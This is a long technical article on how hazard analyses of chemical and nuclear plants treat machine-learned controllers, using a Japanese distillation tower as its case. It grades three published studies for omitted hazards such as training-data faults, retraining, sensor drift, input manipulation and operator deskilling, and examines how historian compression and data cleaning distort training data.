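# Hazards typically omitted from published analyses of machine-learning process control

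## How hazard analysis is done on a plant with a learned controller

Hazard analysis is a structured search, before or during operation, for the ways a system could cause harm. Chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants have used it for decades, and the standard methods were developed when control systems were built from mechanical and electrical parts. Some plants now use a learned controller for part of their process control. This is software that learns how to respond to measurements by fitting a model to data, or by trial and error in a simulator, instead of following rules written by an engineer. Published analyses of such plants mostly examine the controller as it runs when it is approved. They give much less space to what happened to the data before then, and to what happens to the software, sensors and operators afterwards.

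### Conventional and learned controllers

A process controller holds a measured quantity, such as a temperature, a pressure or the level of liquid in a vessel, near a target value by moving something else, usually a valve. The commonest method is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. The controller subtracts the measurement from the target to get an error *e*, and sets the valve from three terms:

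u = K₁·e + K₂·∫e dt + K₃·de/dt

The first term of a PID controller responds to the present error, the second to accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer chooses the three constants and can look them up years later. Where several valves have to work together, engineers may use model predictive control. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) explains that this method uses a mathematical model to forecast the process over a set time window, then picks the moves that best meet an objective within stated limits.

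Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program (the agent) observes the state of the process, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that the designers compute from things like cost, safety or distance from the target. Over many trials it adjusts its policy, the function from states to actions, to maximise the expected total of future rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The finished policy then does the job of the PID formula, computing valve positions from measurements.

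A learned control policy needs very little computing while it runs because most of the computation is done during training. However, Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* that such a policy is optimal only if the training environment is identical to the real plant. They also rate the technique's handling of constraints as immature, and found few uses on physical equipment, mostly for tuning PID loops or controlling small tank systems.

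### The butadiene tower at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, uses a learned controller on a full-size distillation tower that purifies butadiene at its Yokkaichi plant. The substances in the tower boil at similar temperatures, so separating them well requires a steady liquid level and the right amount of heat. Steam supplies some of the heat. The rest is waste heat from other processes, which saves money but varies, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. Rain and sudden cold also disturb the process. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that conventional control could not handle these changes, so operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

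In August 2020 the plant's owner, then part of JSR Corporation, began a joint project with Yokogawa Electric, a supplier of industrial control systems. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had already developed a reinforcement-learning algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers built a simulated tower from the plant's design information and trained the algorithm on it. They checked the resulting policy against past operating data, including its response when problems had occurred. They then checked it against live data, and one test was whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. For six months the policy only recommended valve settings, which operators reviewed and, if they accepted them, typed into the plant's control system.

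Direct control ran from 17 January to 21 February 2022, a period of 35 days (840 hours), with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* recounts that operators rang a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of.

The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and the companies announced the controller's formal adoption in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller had by then kept the tower stable while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C, and had cut the steam used to hold the liquid level by 40% compared with manual control. That figure does not cover the whole plant. At Yokogawa's 2026 user conference, Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the controller had been in use for more than four years without problems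 related to the model.

This account comes from the companies and from trade articles, and Yokogawa sponsored the one in Control Global. The companies' versions are hard to reconcile on one point. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same control model could stay in use after modifications to the plant during a shutdown. The later customer story describes a new, more stable version of the model starting up in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both can be true if the old model would have worked and the engineers replaced it anyway, but an analyst would still need to find out which model the analysis covered.

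Some formal assessment probably took place early on. FDMA (2021), a summary by Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency of reliability assessments for seven industrial AI projects, lists a Yokogawa and JSR case under "Optimization of Operation". The worked entries below are illustrations based on the public description of the tower, not the plant's own study.

### HAZOP: one section of the tower

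In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, five to eight people hold a series of meetings to go through the plant section by section, using the piping and instrumentation diagram. They include design engineers, operating staff and an experienced chairperson from outside. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) gives the order of work. First, the designer explains what the section is for. The team then combines a quantity such as flow, level, pressure or temperature with a guide word such as NO, MORE, LESS or REVERSE. Each pair names a deviation from what the designer intended, and the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and whether the existing safeguards are enough.

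Suppose that one of the tower's two valves sets how much waste heat reaches the reboiler, the heat exchanger that boils the liquid at the foot of the column. One entry might then look like this:

| Column in the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Section | Foot of the tower, with the reboiler and its pipes |
| Quantity | Liquid level |
| Guide word | MORE |
| Deviation | Level higher than the designer intended |
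| Cause | The learned controller closes the waste-heat valve too far, and too little liquid boils off |
| Consequence | Liquid floods the pipe between reboiler and tower; separation fails; product goes out of specification |
| Safeguards | Rule-based limit on the valve; high-level alarm; interlock; operator can switch the AI off |
| Action | Confirm that the alarm has its own level sensor |

The guideline's example, an imaginary column for recovering waste kerosene, has nearly the same row. The cause is "level controller fault", the consequence is a flooded line and a reboiler that stops working, and the team recommends a high-level alarm independent of the level controller. The record does not trace the fault any further. There may be little more to trace in a conventional controller, perhaps a dead circuit board or a badly chosen constant. But a fault in a learned controller could come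 from anything from broken hardware to errors in how a simulator modelled the tower's physics, and the team has to decide how many of these causes to examine.

That decision concerns the system boundary, the line between what an analysis examines and what it takes as given. In HAZOP, analysts set a boundary twice. They first define the system and its boundaries before the meetings start. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) justifies this step by the danger of overlooking elements at the interfaces. For the tower, they would have to decide whether the system includes only the column and its pipework, or also the computer that runs the policy, or the simulator on which the policy learned as well. Then, in the meeting, the guideline limits discussion of each guide word to the marked section, the vessels at its ends and the equipment in between. For the row above,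 that includes the valve and the reboiler but not the simulator, which does not appear on any piping diagram.

Analysts can study control software separately. The New South Wales guideline describes a computer HAZOP, and warns plant managers that the overall study is incomplete until someone has reviewed the electronic systems with that technique or an equivalent. This method replaces the physical quantities of an ordinary HAZOP with properties of software, and the guide words with short phrases. Teikari reproduces a checklist from a Korean project on a reactor protection system, which includes the question of what happens if a sensor value is within its physical range but wrong. A team at Yokkaichi could ask that question, unchanged, about the learned controller.

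In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list each component of the tower, write down the ways it can fail, and trace each failure up to its effect on the whole tower. The analysis covers only the listed components, so someone must decide whether to include the learned policy. Listing the policy's failure modes would still be difficult because, as Teikari notes, engineers know fairly well how a pump or a valve fails but generally do not know the failure modes of software.

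### STPA: the same tower as a control loop

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on the observation that accidents can happen when no part has failed, because components that each meet their specifications can still be unsafe in combination. The handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018) divides the method into four steps.

The analyst first defines the purpose of the analysis, beginning with the losses to prevent. For the tower, these could be injury to people, damage to equipment, and product that fails its specification. The analyst then identifies the hazards. STPA defines a hazard narrowly, as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. "The liquid level in the tower is outside its design limits" is a hazard (H-1). "The level sensor fails" is not, because it describes a component failure that could cause a hazard. The safety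 constraint for H-1 is that the level must stay within its design limits.

The analyst also sets the system's boundary in this first step. Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and advise drawing the boundary around whatever the system's designers have some control over. At Yokkaichi, that includes the valves, the sensors, the learned controller and the operating procedures, but not the weather. The analyst could include Yokogawa's engineers, who built the simulator and later revised the model, as another controller above the software, or leave them out.

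The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. The operators are at the top and can start and stop the AI. The learned controller is below them and sends positions to the two valves, subject to the rule-based limits. The valves act on the tower, and readings of level, temperature and flow go back up to the controller and the operators. Each controller has a control algorithm, which selects the commands, and a process model, which is its representation of the process. Leveson and Thomas note that even the three constants of a PID controller encode assumptions about how the process behaves. A learned controller has comparable assumptions in its fitted policy, but no one can read them directly.

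In the third step the analyst takes each command in turn and looks for unsafe control actions. There are four ways for a command to be unsafe. The controller may fail to give it, may give it when it should not, may give it too early, too late or out of order, or may stop it too soon or keep it up too long. A complete entry has five parts: the source, the type, the command, the context and the link to a hazard. Here is one for the tower:

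> UCA-1: The learned controller [source] provides [type] a command to open the waste-heat valve further [command] while the liquid level is already below its lower design limit [context]. [H-1]

More heat boils off more liquid, so a low level drops further. The context has to describe the true state of the tower. "While the controller reads the level as normal" would be a mistake at this point, because it introduces a cause.

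In the fourth step, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which describe what could cause the unsafe action. The handbook gives four kinds of reason why the controller might open that valve with the level so low: its hardware fails, its algorithm is inadequate, another controller sends it an unsafe command, or its process model does not match reality. For example, the tower's level might fall while the level transmitter is frozen and keeps sending its last good reading. The controller's process model is then out of date, and it opens the valve to use more waste heat. The analyst also considers cases in which the controller gives the right command but the valve sticks.

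Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that the older methods found, and many more. Leveson originated STPA, so independent confirmation would be useful. Teikari, who reviewed the methods for the Finnish nuclear safety programme, considered the experience with STPA so far very positive but wanted to see more experience from independent users.

### Interlocks and the five hazards

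An interlock is a device, independent of the controller, that forces the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed. The Yokkaichi engineers kept the existing interlocks and alarms active, and Sakura told the 2026 conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". A HAZOP team that judges the safeguards sufficient records no action and moves to the next guide word. But in STPA, UCA-1 stays on the list even if a perfect interlock guards against it, because the method assumes the worst case, in which the safeguard may not work or may not suit the situation.

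The tower example partly supports the stricter habit. An interlock on liquid level acts only at a threshold. The learned controller normally keeps the level within 5% of its target, but it can run the tower badly anywhere between that band and the threshold without triggering the interlock. The interlock also needs a reliable measurement, which is why the guideline's kerosene team wanted an alarm independent of the level controller. When operators switch the AI off, they return to the old way of running the plant, which for these two valves meant a person making an adjustment every 15 minutes.

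Five hazards of a learned controller tend to be absent from published analyses, or to get no more than a mention:

- Faults in the training data can enter anywhere in the training-data pipeline, which is everything that happens to data between the plant or simulator and the fitted model.
- Retraining means fitting the model again, wholly or partly, after the plant has approved it for use, so that the controller in service is no longer the one the analysts examined.
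- Sensor drift is a slow change in a sensor's error, so that the reading moves while the measured quantity does not.
- Input manipulation is the deliberate falsification of the measurements that a running controller receives.
- Deskilling is the gradual loss of an operator's ability to do a task that automation now does, such as balancing two valves by hand on a wet night.

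## What the published analyses include and what they leave out

A published analysis can fall short on one of these five hazards in more than one way. The authors may give sensor drift a single word in a list of faults, or announce that retraining is outside their scope, or bring up neither. Four grades keep these cases apart:

- Analysed: the authors give causes of the hazard and safeguards against it.
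- Named: the hazard appears only as a word or a table row.
- Excluded: the authors state that they leave the hazard out.
- Absent: the hazard does not appear.

Every grade except "analysed" counts as an omission. Mentioning a broader category does not count as naming a hazard. "Sensor failure", for example, covers dead, noisy and drifting sensors, but an analyst who writes it may mean only dead ones. Under a more lenient rule, several of the grades below would change from "absent" to "named".

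Published analyses rarely state clearly what they exclude. There is a clear exclusion in ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), but this is a review written to advise Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, not a hazard analysis. The reviewers warn that a system that keeps learning during operation can become unsafe as its behaviour changes. They then assume, unless they state otherwise, that a system learns once, before deployment, so readers know what still needs examining. But the assumption leaves out controllers that engineers retrain away from the plant and then reinstall. Something like this may have happened at Yokkaichi in April 2022, when a new version of the model started up.

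### How much an absence proves

A hazard described here as "absent" is missing from the published text. The analysts may still have covered it in unpublished worksheets, and this is more likely for shorter papers.

Suppose that a full study is as likely as not to cover retraining, in a single entry, and that its authors print a third of their entries, chosen without regard to subject. If the entry exists, it has a two-in-three chance of staying out of print. A reader who finds no mention of retraining should then lower the probability that the study covers it from 50% to 40%, and no further:

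(0.5 × 2/3) ÷ (0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.4

Authors do not pick entries at random. Those writing about AI in a control room would probably print the entries specific to AI first, so a missing entry on retraining is stronger evidence than this calculation suggests. It is still weak evidence, and two of the three plant studies described below are short papers whose authors state that they show only part of their results.

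Companies' studies of their own plants are a bigger gap in the published record. According to *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* (2026), a chemical plant must have a comprehensive HAZOP before it starts operating and must revise it every few years. If so, any chemical plant with a learned controller has at least one HAZOP on file, and a recent revision might cover the controller in detail. Companies normally keep these files private. Outsiders cannot tell whether the HAZOP for the butadiene tower has a row on sensor drift, so they cannot count that hazard as either omitted or covered. What researchers and consultants publish therefore cannot show how many working plants have overlooked a hazard.

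### A survey of 31 papers

The best available count comes from outside the process industries. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed the use of STPA on physical systems with machine-learned parts and knew of no earlier survey on the subject. They searched titles and abstracts for STPA or STAMP (the accident theory behind it) in combination with "learning enabled systems", "robotics & autonomous systems" or "machine learning". They excluded papers that were shorter than four pages or not in English. The search found 144 papers, 85 of which mentioned STPA only in the introduction, related work or plans for future work. A closer reading of the other 59 left 31 that applied STPA to a learning system.

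The survey's table records which process the analysts drew as control loops in each of the 31 analyses. All 31 include loops for the system in operation, but only two also include loops for its development, when people collect the data and then train and test the model. Five cover security as well as safety.

Qi and colleagues conclude that most studies look only at what happens after deployment, although the root cause of a failure may be in the data or the training. They had an interest in finding this gap, because the same paper introduces DeepSTPA, which extends the method to those earlier stages, but their table supports the counts.

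According to the table, the analysts modified STPA or combined it with something else in 17 of the 31 papers. Both papers that modelled development are among the 17, but two papers are too few to show that analysts model development only when they change the method. If you pick two of the 31 papers at random, the chance that both come from the 17 is 17/31 × 16/30, or about 29%.

The overlap between development and security is harder to attribute to chance. Both papers that modelled development also treated security, and two of the 31 papers picked at random would both be among the five on security only about 2% of the time (5/31 × 4/30). Perhaps anyone who considers an attacker has to ask who has access to the software before it reaches the customer. But the 2% makes the pattern seem stronger than it is, because it was noticed after the fact in a table where a reader could have looked for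 many others. Two of the five security papers used STPA unmodified, so treating security did not require a modified method either.

The survey is a limited guide to process plants. Eleven of the papers concern autonomous ground vehicles and five concern ships. The rest include papers on drones, collaborative and mobile robots, an automatic crane and a smart television. The paper closest to a process plant uses STPA to assess the reliability of the people involved in the emergency shutdown of equipment that transfers liquefied natural gas between ships. Some of the 31 systems may have had no learned part, since the search terms admitted any autonomous system. A conventionally programmed crane, for example, has no training data for an analysis to omit. If several of the papers cover such systems, the figure of two in 31 is unfairly low.

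The table has no column for retraining, sensor drift or deskilling, and a paper that models only the system in operation might cover all three or none of them. The survey also stops in 2023. Researchers have since continued to adapt the standard methods to learning systems, as in *From Silos to Systems* (2024) and *RL-STPA* (2026). *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) had already done this for HAZOP. But new methods do not show what analysts do when they examine a plant.

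### Three studies of learned control in plants

This section covers studies of the hazards or reliability of chemical, water, power or nuclear plants in which a machine-learned component controls the process or supplies values on which its control depends. Enough of each study's text must also be public to grade. A search focused mainly on 2024 to 2026 found three such studies, but it was not a systematic review and may have missed others. The three do not include the worked records that accompany Japan's plant-safety guidelines, which raise the separate question of how one review relies on another.

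All three concern nuclear reactors, and none concerns a controller in service. The search found no published hazard analysis of the one at Yokkaichi.

#### Start-up of a Korean reactor

Kwon, Kim and Koo (2020), in *Application of STPA Methodology to Safety Analysis of Operation Automation System*, applied STPA to software that their employer, the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, was developing to start up and shut down a reactor. Most of this software is a rule-based system that follows the plant's written procedures. A neural network takes over where the procedures leave decisions to the operator's experience. The paper's example is the formation of a bubble in the pressuriser, the vessel that keeps the reactor's coolant under pressure, on the way from cold to hot shutdown. This step involves many variables, and different operators handle the pressure and temperature differently.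 The network is recurrent, meaning it carries information forward from one time step to the next, and the prototype relies on a simulator of a pressurised water reactor.

The team listed five hazards. Four are states of the plant: a release of radioactive material, a reactor that is too hot, equipment running beyond its limits, and a reactor shutdown. The fifth, "AI software failure", is the only one they examined in depth. By the definition in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, it is a component failure, not a hazard.

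This choice changes what the analysis can find. An analyst who started from excessive reactor temperature would ask when a particular command to the pressuriser's heaters becomes unsafe. Instead of such commands, the Korean table's column of unsafe control actions lists project failures, such as insufficient testing, unclear requirements and poorly verified software. This is an irregular use of STPA, but it took the team further back into development than nearly all the papers in the survey by Qi and colleagues, because asking why software fails leads naturally to asking how people made it.

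The table has two entries on training data, one for too little data and one for errors in it. The matching requirements are that there should be enough data and that it should have no errors. Earlier in the paper, Kwon and colleagues describe deriving safety constraints as "simply reversing the conditions", and they appear to have done the same here. They do not say how many recorded start-ups would be enough, how an error might get into the records, or who would look for it. The grade for training-data faults is therefore "named".

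No entry covers retraining. The closest is a warning that configuration management, which tracks the installed software version, may not be working properly. Good configuration management would catch a retrained network installed without a record, but not one that was recorded and installed correctly and now handles the pressuriser worse than the old one did.

Sensor drift is also absent. The paper calls for a design robust enough to detect and cope with "poor and/or missing data", which would cover a frozen or disconnected sensor. It might not cover a slowly drifting one, since the readings keep arriving and each looks plausible. As for input manipulation, the paper mentions in its accounts of the first two steps that STPA can also be used for security, but it contains no entry on an attack.

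The last row of the table requires that the switch from automatic to manual operation work when the AI fails. The table doesn't cover whether the operator who takes over can still do the job, so it omits deskilling too. This may be the most important gap in the analysis, because the network is meant to do the part of the start-up that depends on operators' experience. If it does this reliably for ten years, few people in the control room will have formed a pressuriser bubble by hand.

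The earlier caveat applies to all these absences. The paper is short and states that its table shows only "a part" of the unsafe control actions derived in the analysis.

#### Handing control back to a person

*Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (2025), by Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues at the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald, is entirely about the moment of takeover, to which the Korean team gave one row. It cites a 2010 incident at the American plant Arkansas Nuclear One, when an incomplete transfer of the control rods from automatic to manual control let the reactor's power rise rapidly within about 40 seconds.

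Their analysis covers a single hazard, an inadequate transfer of responsibility between machine and human that leads to a loss of control over radiological hazards. They define five levels of automation and find that takeover matters at two of them, shared control and machine control under constant supervision. For these levels they list seven generic actions, such as "machine requests takeover by human", and work out how each could be unsafe. They print ten unsafe behaviours, which they note are "only a fragment", including one where the human takes over without fully knowing the current state of the process.

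One cause of these behaviours is incomplete coverage in the AI's training data. The paper gives no safeguard specific to this hazard, so it is again classed as "named". The paper mentions sensor failures and a controller that misreads noise in its sensor data, but not drift or deliberate falsification of the readings.

In a list of AI's limitations, the text states that such systems cannot adapt to unforeseen situations without reprogramming or retraining. It presents retraining as a remedy but omits the hazard that a retrained system might act differently at the next takeover.

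The grade for deskilling is the most debatable of the twelve in the table below. The paper lists a lack of training or experience as a reason an operator might misread the signs that call for a takeover. It recommends better training, and also that operators stay actively engaged and avoid relying too much on the automation. These measures would all help against deskilling, but the paper describes an operator who has not learned enough. Deskilling is the loss of an ability the operator once had, and the remedy is regular practice rather than initial training. Under the strict rule, the grade is therefore "absent".

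Mascherona and colleagues also state that their paper "merely assumes that AI is in principle suitable" for safety-critical use. This comes close to an exclusion, but it does not count as one for any of the five hazards because a reader cannot tell which of them the assumption covers.

#### A neural network that estimates fuel temperature

An appendix to *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, analyses the reliability of an actual neural network. The network was trained on simulated accidents in a sodium-cooled reactor, the Experimental Breeder Reactor II. In each accident, one of the two main coolant pumps slows down. The network uses the coolant flow and the temperature above the core to estimate the temperature at the centre of the hottest fuel, which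 no sensor measures. Its estimate guides the response to the failing pump, but the network does not operate any equipment itself.

The authors' concern is that the network may meet conditions unlike those in its training data. They trained it on 125 simulated accidents in which the fuel temperature ranged from 606 to 698°C. One of their three test sets goes up to 728°C. To catch predictions with too little support, they calculate a score for each one:

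r = Q × (K₁ + K₂ + … + Kₙ)/n

Here Q is the network's success rate on its own training data. A new case consists of the readings and the prediction, and each K measures how close that case is to one of n nearby training cases. K is 1 for an exact match and falls towards 0 with distance. If a network is right on 95% of its training data and the K values for a new case average 0.8, the score is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. When the score is below a threshold chosen by the designers, the control system rejects the prediction and can use a conventional function instead.

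This gives a cause (gaps in the training data) and a safeguard (the score), so the grade is "analysed", but only for coverage. Shorthill and colleagues assume that the training data is sound enough to serve as evidence for the network's predictions, and their score cannot detect data that is consistently wrong. If the simulator put the fuel temperature 30°C too low whenever the flow was weak, the network would learn the same error. Its predictions would then be very close to the training cases, and the score would be high.

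The report also includes a simulation of a drifting temperature sensor, with the same score applied as a filter, so the table marks sensor drift as "analysed". The table leaves the remaining hazards ungraded because "absent" would have to be true of the whole report, which covers several other projects, including work on failures common to more than one system and on the use of language models in hazard analysis.

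| Study | Method and subject | Training-data faults | Retraining | Sensor drift | Input manipulation | Deskilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues | STPA of a neural network for reactor start-up | Named | Absent (nearest: configuration management) | Absent (nearest: poor or missing data) | Absent | Absent (nearest: switch to manual) |
| Shorthill and colleagues | Reliability analysis of a network that estimates fuel temperature | Analysed, for coverage only | Ungraded | Analysed | Ungraded | Ungraded |
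| Mascherona and colleagues | STPA of takeover between AI and operator | Named | Absent (appears as a remedy) | Absent (nearest: sensor failure) | Absent | Absent (nearest: lack of training or experience) |

Both "analysed" grades belong to the one study that had a trained network to experiment on. The other two were based on a design or on no particular plant, and the faults of a training set are hard to analyse before it exists. This may explain the difference in grades, but three studies are too few to establish it. The table also cannot show whether analysts have improved since 2020, because the studies differ in much more than their dates.

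### Related work that the table leaves out

The table omits four publications whose titles suggest they belong in it. *Hazard Analysis with STPA Methods* examines the control of molten steel level in a mould at an Algerian steelworks, a task very like the one at Yokkaichi, but the controller is a conventional programmable one. *Optimizing Information Automation Using a New Method Based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Joe, Hettinger and colleagues, 2023) covers systems that handle information in nuclear plants, not control systems. *Process safety in the era of AI* (Tiwari, Gill and Nayak) reviews obstacles to using AI across process safety, including the integrity and provenance of data. A framework from EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, covers failure modes and risk scenarios for AI in the power sector. Neither of the last two analyses a particular controller.

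The word "AI" causes confusion. Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, counts ordinary control systems, alarms and emergency shutdown systems as AI, and focuses his risk analysis on them. He classes machine-learning controllers separately, as still being tested in industry. Even so, he lists biased data, adversarial attacks (inputs designed to mislead a model) and growing cybersecurity problems among the challenges.

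Wen's calculation also shows how an analysis can include operators but treat their skill as fixed. He uses layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. His typical values are 0.01 for a control loop and 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm. For an initiating event that occurs once in ten years and is covered by both safeguards, the result is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one accident in 10,000 years. If the operators lost so much practice that they mishandled half of all alarms, it would be one in 2,000 years, but the formula reflects that loss only if someone updates the 0.1. Wen also draws on a nuclear-industry database that adjusts human error for factors such as training and familiarity with the scenario, which an analyst could use as a starting point for the update.

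A companion paper by the same author comes closer to the five hazards. Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, studies conflicts between operators and automated systems, again using "AI" for automation of every kind. He names drift among the common sensor faults. He also names the injection of false data into sensors, and "data pollution" attacks on a model. His basic measure is the difference between what the machine observes and what the human observes:

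difference = (sensor fault + cyberattack) − (human error + sabotage)

The true value of the measured quantity appears in both the operator's and the machine's observations, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. A drifting sensor therefore appears as a growing disagreement between operator and machine, which allows an accident and an attack to be treated in the same terms. But this works only if the operator has some information about the process that does not come from that sensor. If the operator and the learned controller at Yokkaichi both read the liquid level from one transmitter, its error enters both observations, and the difference stays at zero while the level changes. Wen and Khan (2024) have since continued this line of work in *A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems*.

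Separate security studies cover input manipulation. Yockey (2023), in *Cyber Risk Assessment of Traditional and Automated Machine Learning*, presents a method for identifying cyber risks and attack threats to machine learning in the autonomous control of advanced reactors. Idaho National Laboratory's *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense*, written with the Georgia Tech Research Institute, examines how attackers could exploit learned control in such reactors and proposes defences. Although these studies concern the same kind of plant, neither Kwon and colleagues nor Mascherona and colleagues publish an entry on input manipulation. A plant manager who read only those two STPA papers would therefore miss a hazard that specialists already know about.

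## Training data and retraining

Three faults can leave a plant with a badly trained controller. Engineers may train the first version on bad data. They may train the first version on good data, but train the next on bad data collected during operation. Or the update may make the controller worse even though all the data is good. These faults are easy to confuse because they all lead to poor decisions about the valves.

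| Fault | How it could happen at a distillation tower | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data at first training | The archive contains almost no start-ups, so the policy has never dealt with a cold column | Inspect the training data before approval |
| Bad data gathered later | A level transmitter begins to drift after approval, and its readings enter the next training set | Inspect the new data before each retraining |
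| Bad update from good data | The new version handles normal running better and start-up worse | Compare the old and new versions in each operating condition |

A team that analyses the tower before approval can find bad data only in the initial training set, because the later data and the new version do not exist yet. The Korean requirement that training data be sufficient and free of errors would not prevent a bad update either, because an update can be bad even when its data meets that requirement.

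### From the sensor to the historian

A model cannot learn from a quantity that the plant does not measure. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated polymer reactor built to test controllers that learn from plant records. An initiator, a chemical that starts the reaction, goes in with the raw material. The reaction gives off heat, and with enough initiator present it can run away at about 365 K, only 10 to 15 K above the normal operating temperatures. The controller receives the reactor temperature, the concentrations of raw material and polymer, and the rate at which initiator enters, but not the amount of initiator already in the vessel. Two moments can therefore look alike in the records although one is much closer to a runaway.

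Readings then go to the historian, the database that stores a plant's measurements. If it stores one reading a minute, it can miss a pressure surge that lasts twenty seconds. Many historians also compress the data. AVEVA, which sells the PI historian, documents a common method called swinging-door compression. This method stores selected readings and fills in the rest of the signal by interpolating between them.

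Suppose an engineer sets the threshold for a temperature at 0.5°C. The program marks one pivot 0.5°C above the last stored reading and another 0.5°C below it. It then swings a line from each pivot, like a door on a hinge, just far enough to keep every newer reading between the two lines. When the lines open wider than parallel, no single straight line from the stored reading passes within 0.5°C of all the newer ones, so the program stores the last reading that still fitted and starts again from there. If a steady temperature rises by 0.4°C for a minute and then falls back, the archive does not show the change.

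*The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses* (Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah, 2004) examined an archive of 21 measurements from Celanese Canada. For one measurement, the historian had kept about one reading in 94. Only five of the 21 had a compression factor of 3 or less, the most the researchers would accept for data analysis, and then only "with caution". The original readings were "lost forever", so nobody could tell which events were missing.

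The same researchers compressed three sets of uncompressed flow readings from BP to measure the damage. Compression reduced the variance and shifted the mean slightly. They also warned that the size of a brief event might not be recoverable. Two of the signals were originally linear but tested as non-linear once the compression factor went above 3. A model fitted to such records would learn some behaviour that came from the storage program rather than the plant.

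Engineers can check data for compression before training a model. A redrawn signal consists of straight lines, so its second difference (the change in slope from one reading to the next) is zero except where two lines meet. Counting the non-zero values gives the number of stored points. One measurement in the Celanese archive had 1,500 readings but only 36 straight segments, a compression factor of about 42. The true factor was higher because the redrawn readings were further apart than the original samples.

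Storage has become much cheaper since 2004, and Thornhill and colleagues already knew of newer historians that kept uncompressed data. But old archives remain compressed, and compression is still used. *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems* (Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues at Saudi Aramco, 2025) reports that excessive compression of synthetic signals hid 35% of brief anomalies and understated the standard deviation by 8%.

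They also fitted several kinds of model to a synthetic temperature signal, once in its raw form and once after compression had cut it from 1,000 points to 32. The average error of a traditional time-series model rose from 0.23 to 0.70. For linear regression, it fell from 0.20 to 0.04. (The paper's description of the squared errors contradicts its own tables, so the absolute errors are the safer figures.)

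The fall is at least as worrying as the rise. Straight lines are easy to predict. So large an improvement suggests that the team also tested its models on compressed data, and if so, the score of 0.04 measures how well the regression predicts the archive. The real temperature has small rises and dips and could be harder to predict. An engineer who saw only the two scores would choose the compressed data.

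### The operators' reasons for acting

A plant's data historian records that someone opened a valve, but often not why. The guide *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) gives an example from distillation. Reflux is liquid that the operator returns to the top of the column, and more of it normally makes the top product purer. But in the plant's records, high reflux went with low purity, because operators and the controller both raised the reflux whenever purity fell. A program that simply fitted purity to reflux would learn the relationship backwards, and a controller that relied on it would reduce the reflux when it should raise it.

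Statistical methods can recover the true relationship from such data, but only if analysts know that feedback was present, which may be hard to establish years later. As Durkin and colleagues note, plant records come from an unknown policy that could be any mixture of manual operation and supervisory control. If an operator cut the steam because a pump was making a strange noise, the explanation is more likely to be in a paper logbook than in the historian.

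A further problem is that data from a stable, controlled process usually varies too little to reveal how the process works, as *A novel corrective-source term approach to modeling unknown physics* (2022) points out in a study of aluminium extraction. Control engineers call the missing property persistency of excitation, meaning that the inputs vary enough, and in enough different ways, to show each one's effect. If the operators of a tower always opened the steam valve and the waste-heat valve together, no amount of data from that period would show what either valve does alone. The aluminium researchers added random disturbances to their simulated inputs to get round this, but a plant manager would be more reluctant to allow that on a real column full of butadiene.

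### Cleaning, labelling and fitting

Before training, engineers remove records that look wrong. A common rule deletes any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean. Suppose a column normally runs at 80°C, give or take a degree, and start-up readings of around 60°C make up 0.5% of the records. The standard deviation of the whole set is then about 1.7°C, so the rule deletes everything below about 75°C. The resulting data set looks cleaner but contains none of the start-up readings.

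Upsets can disappear in the same way because they are unusual by definition. The rule exists because some unusual readings are faulty. Only someone who knows the plant can tell a failed thermocouple from a column that was cooling rapidly, and that person may not be on the team that prepares the data.

Labelling gives each record the answer or score from which the model learns. In reinforcement learning, this is the reward. Durkin and colleagues subtract 1,000 points for a thermal runaway, but their paper defines a runaway in two ways. In the formula, the penalty applies when the temperature error passes −50, which presumably means that the reactor is 50 K hotter than its target. In the text, it applies when the reactor temperature drops below −50°C. The error is probably only in the text and not in the program, but a programmer who followed the text would create a penalty that never applied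 to an overheating reactor. The penalty in the formula also applies late, because with a target of 350 K it begins at 400 K, although the runaway starts at about 365 K. Between those temperatures, the controller loses only the few points that it loses for any growing error.

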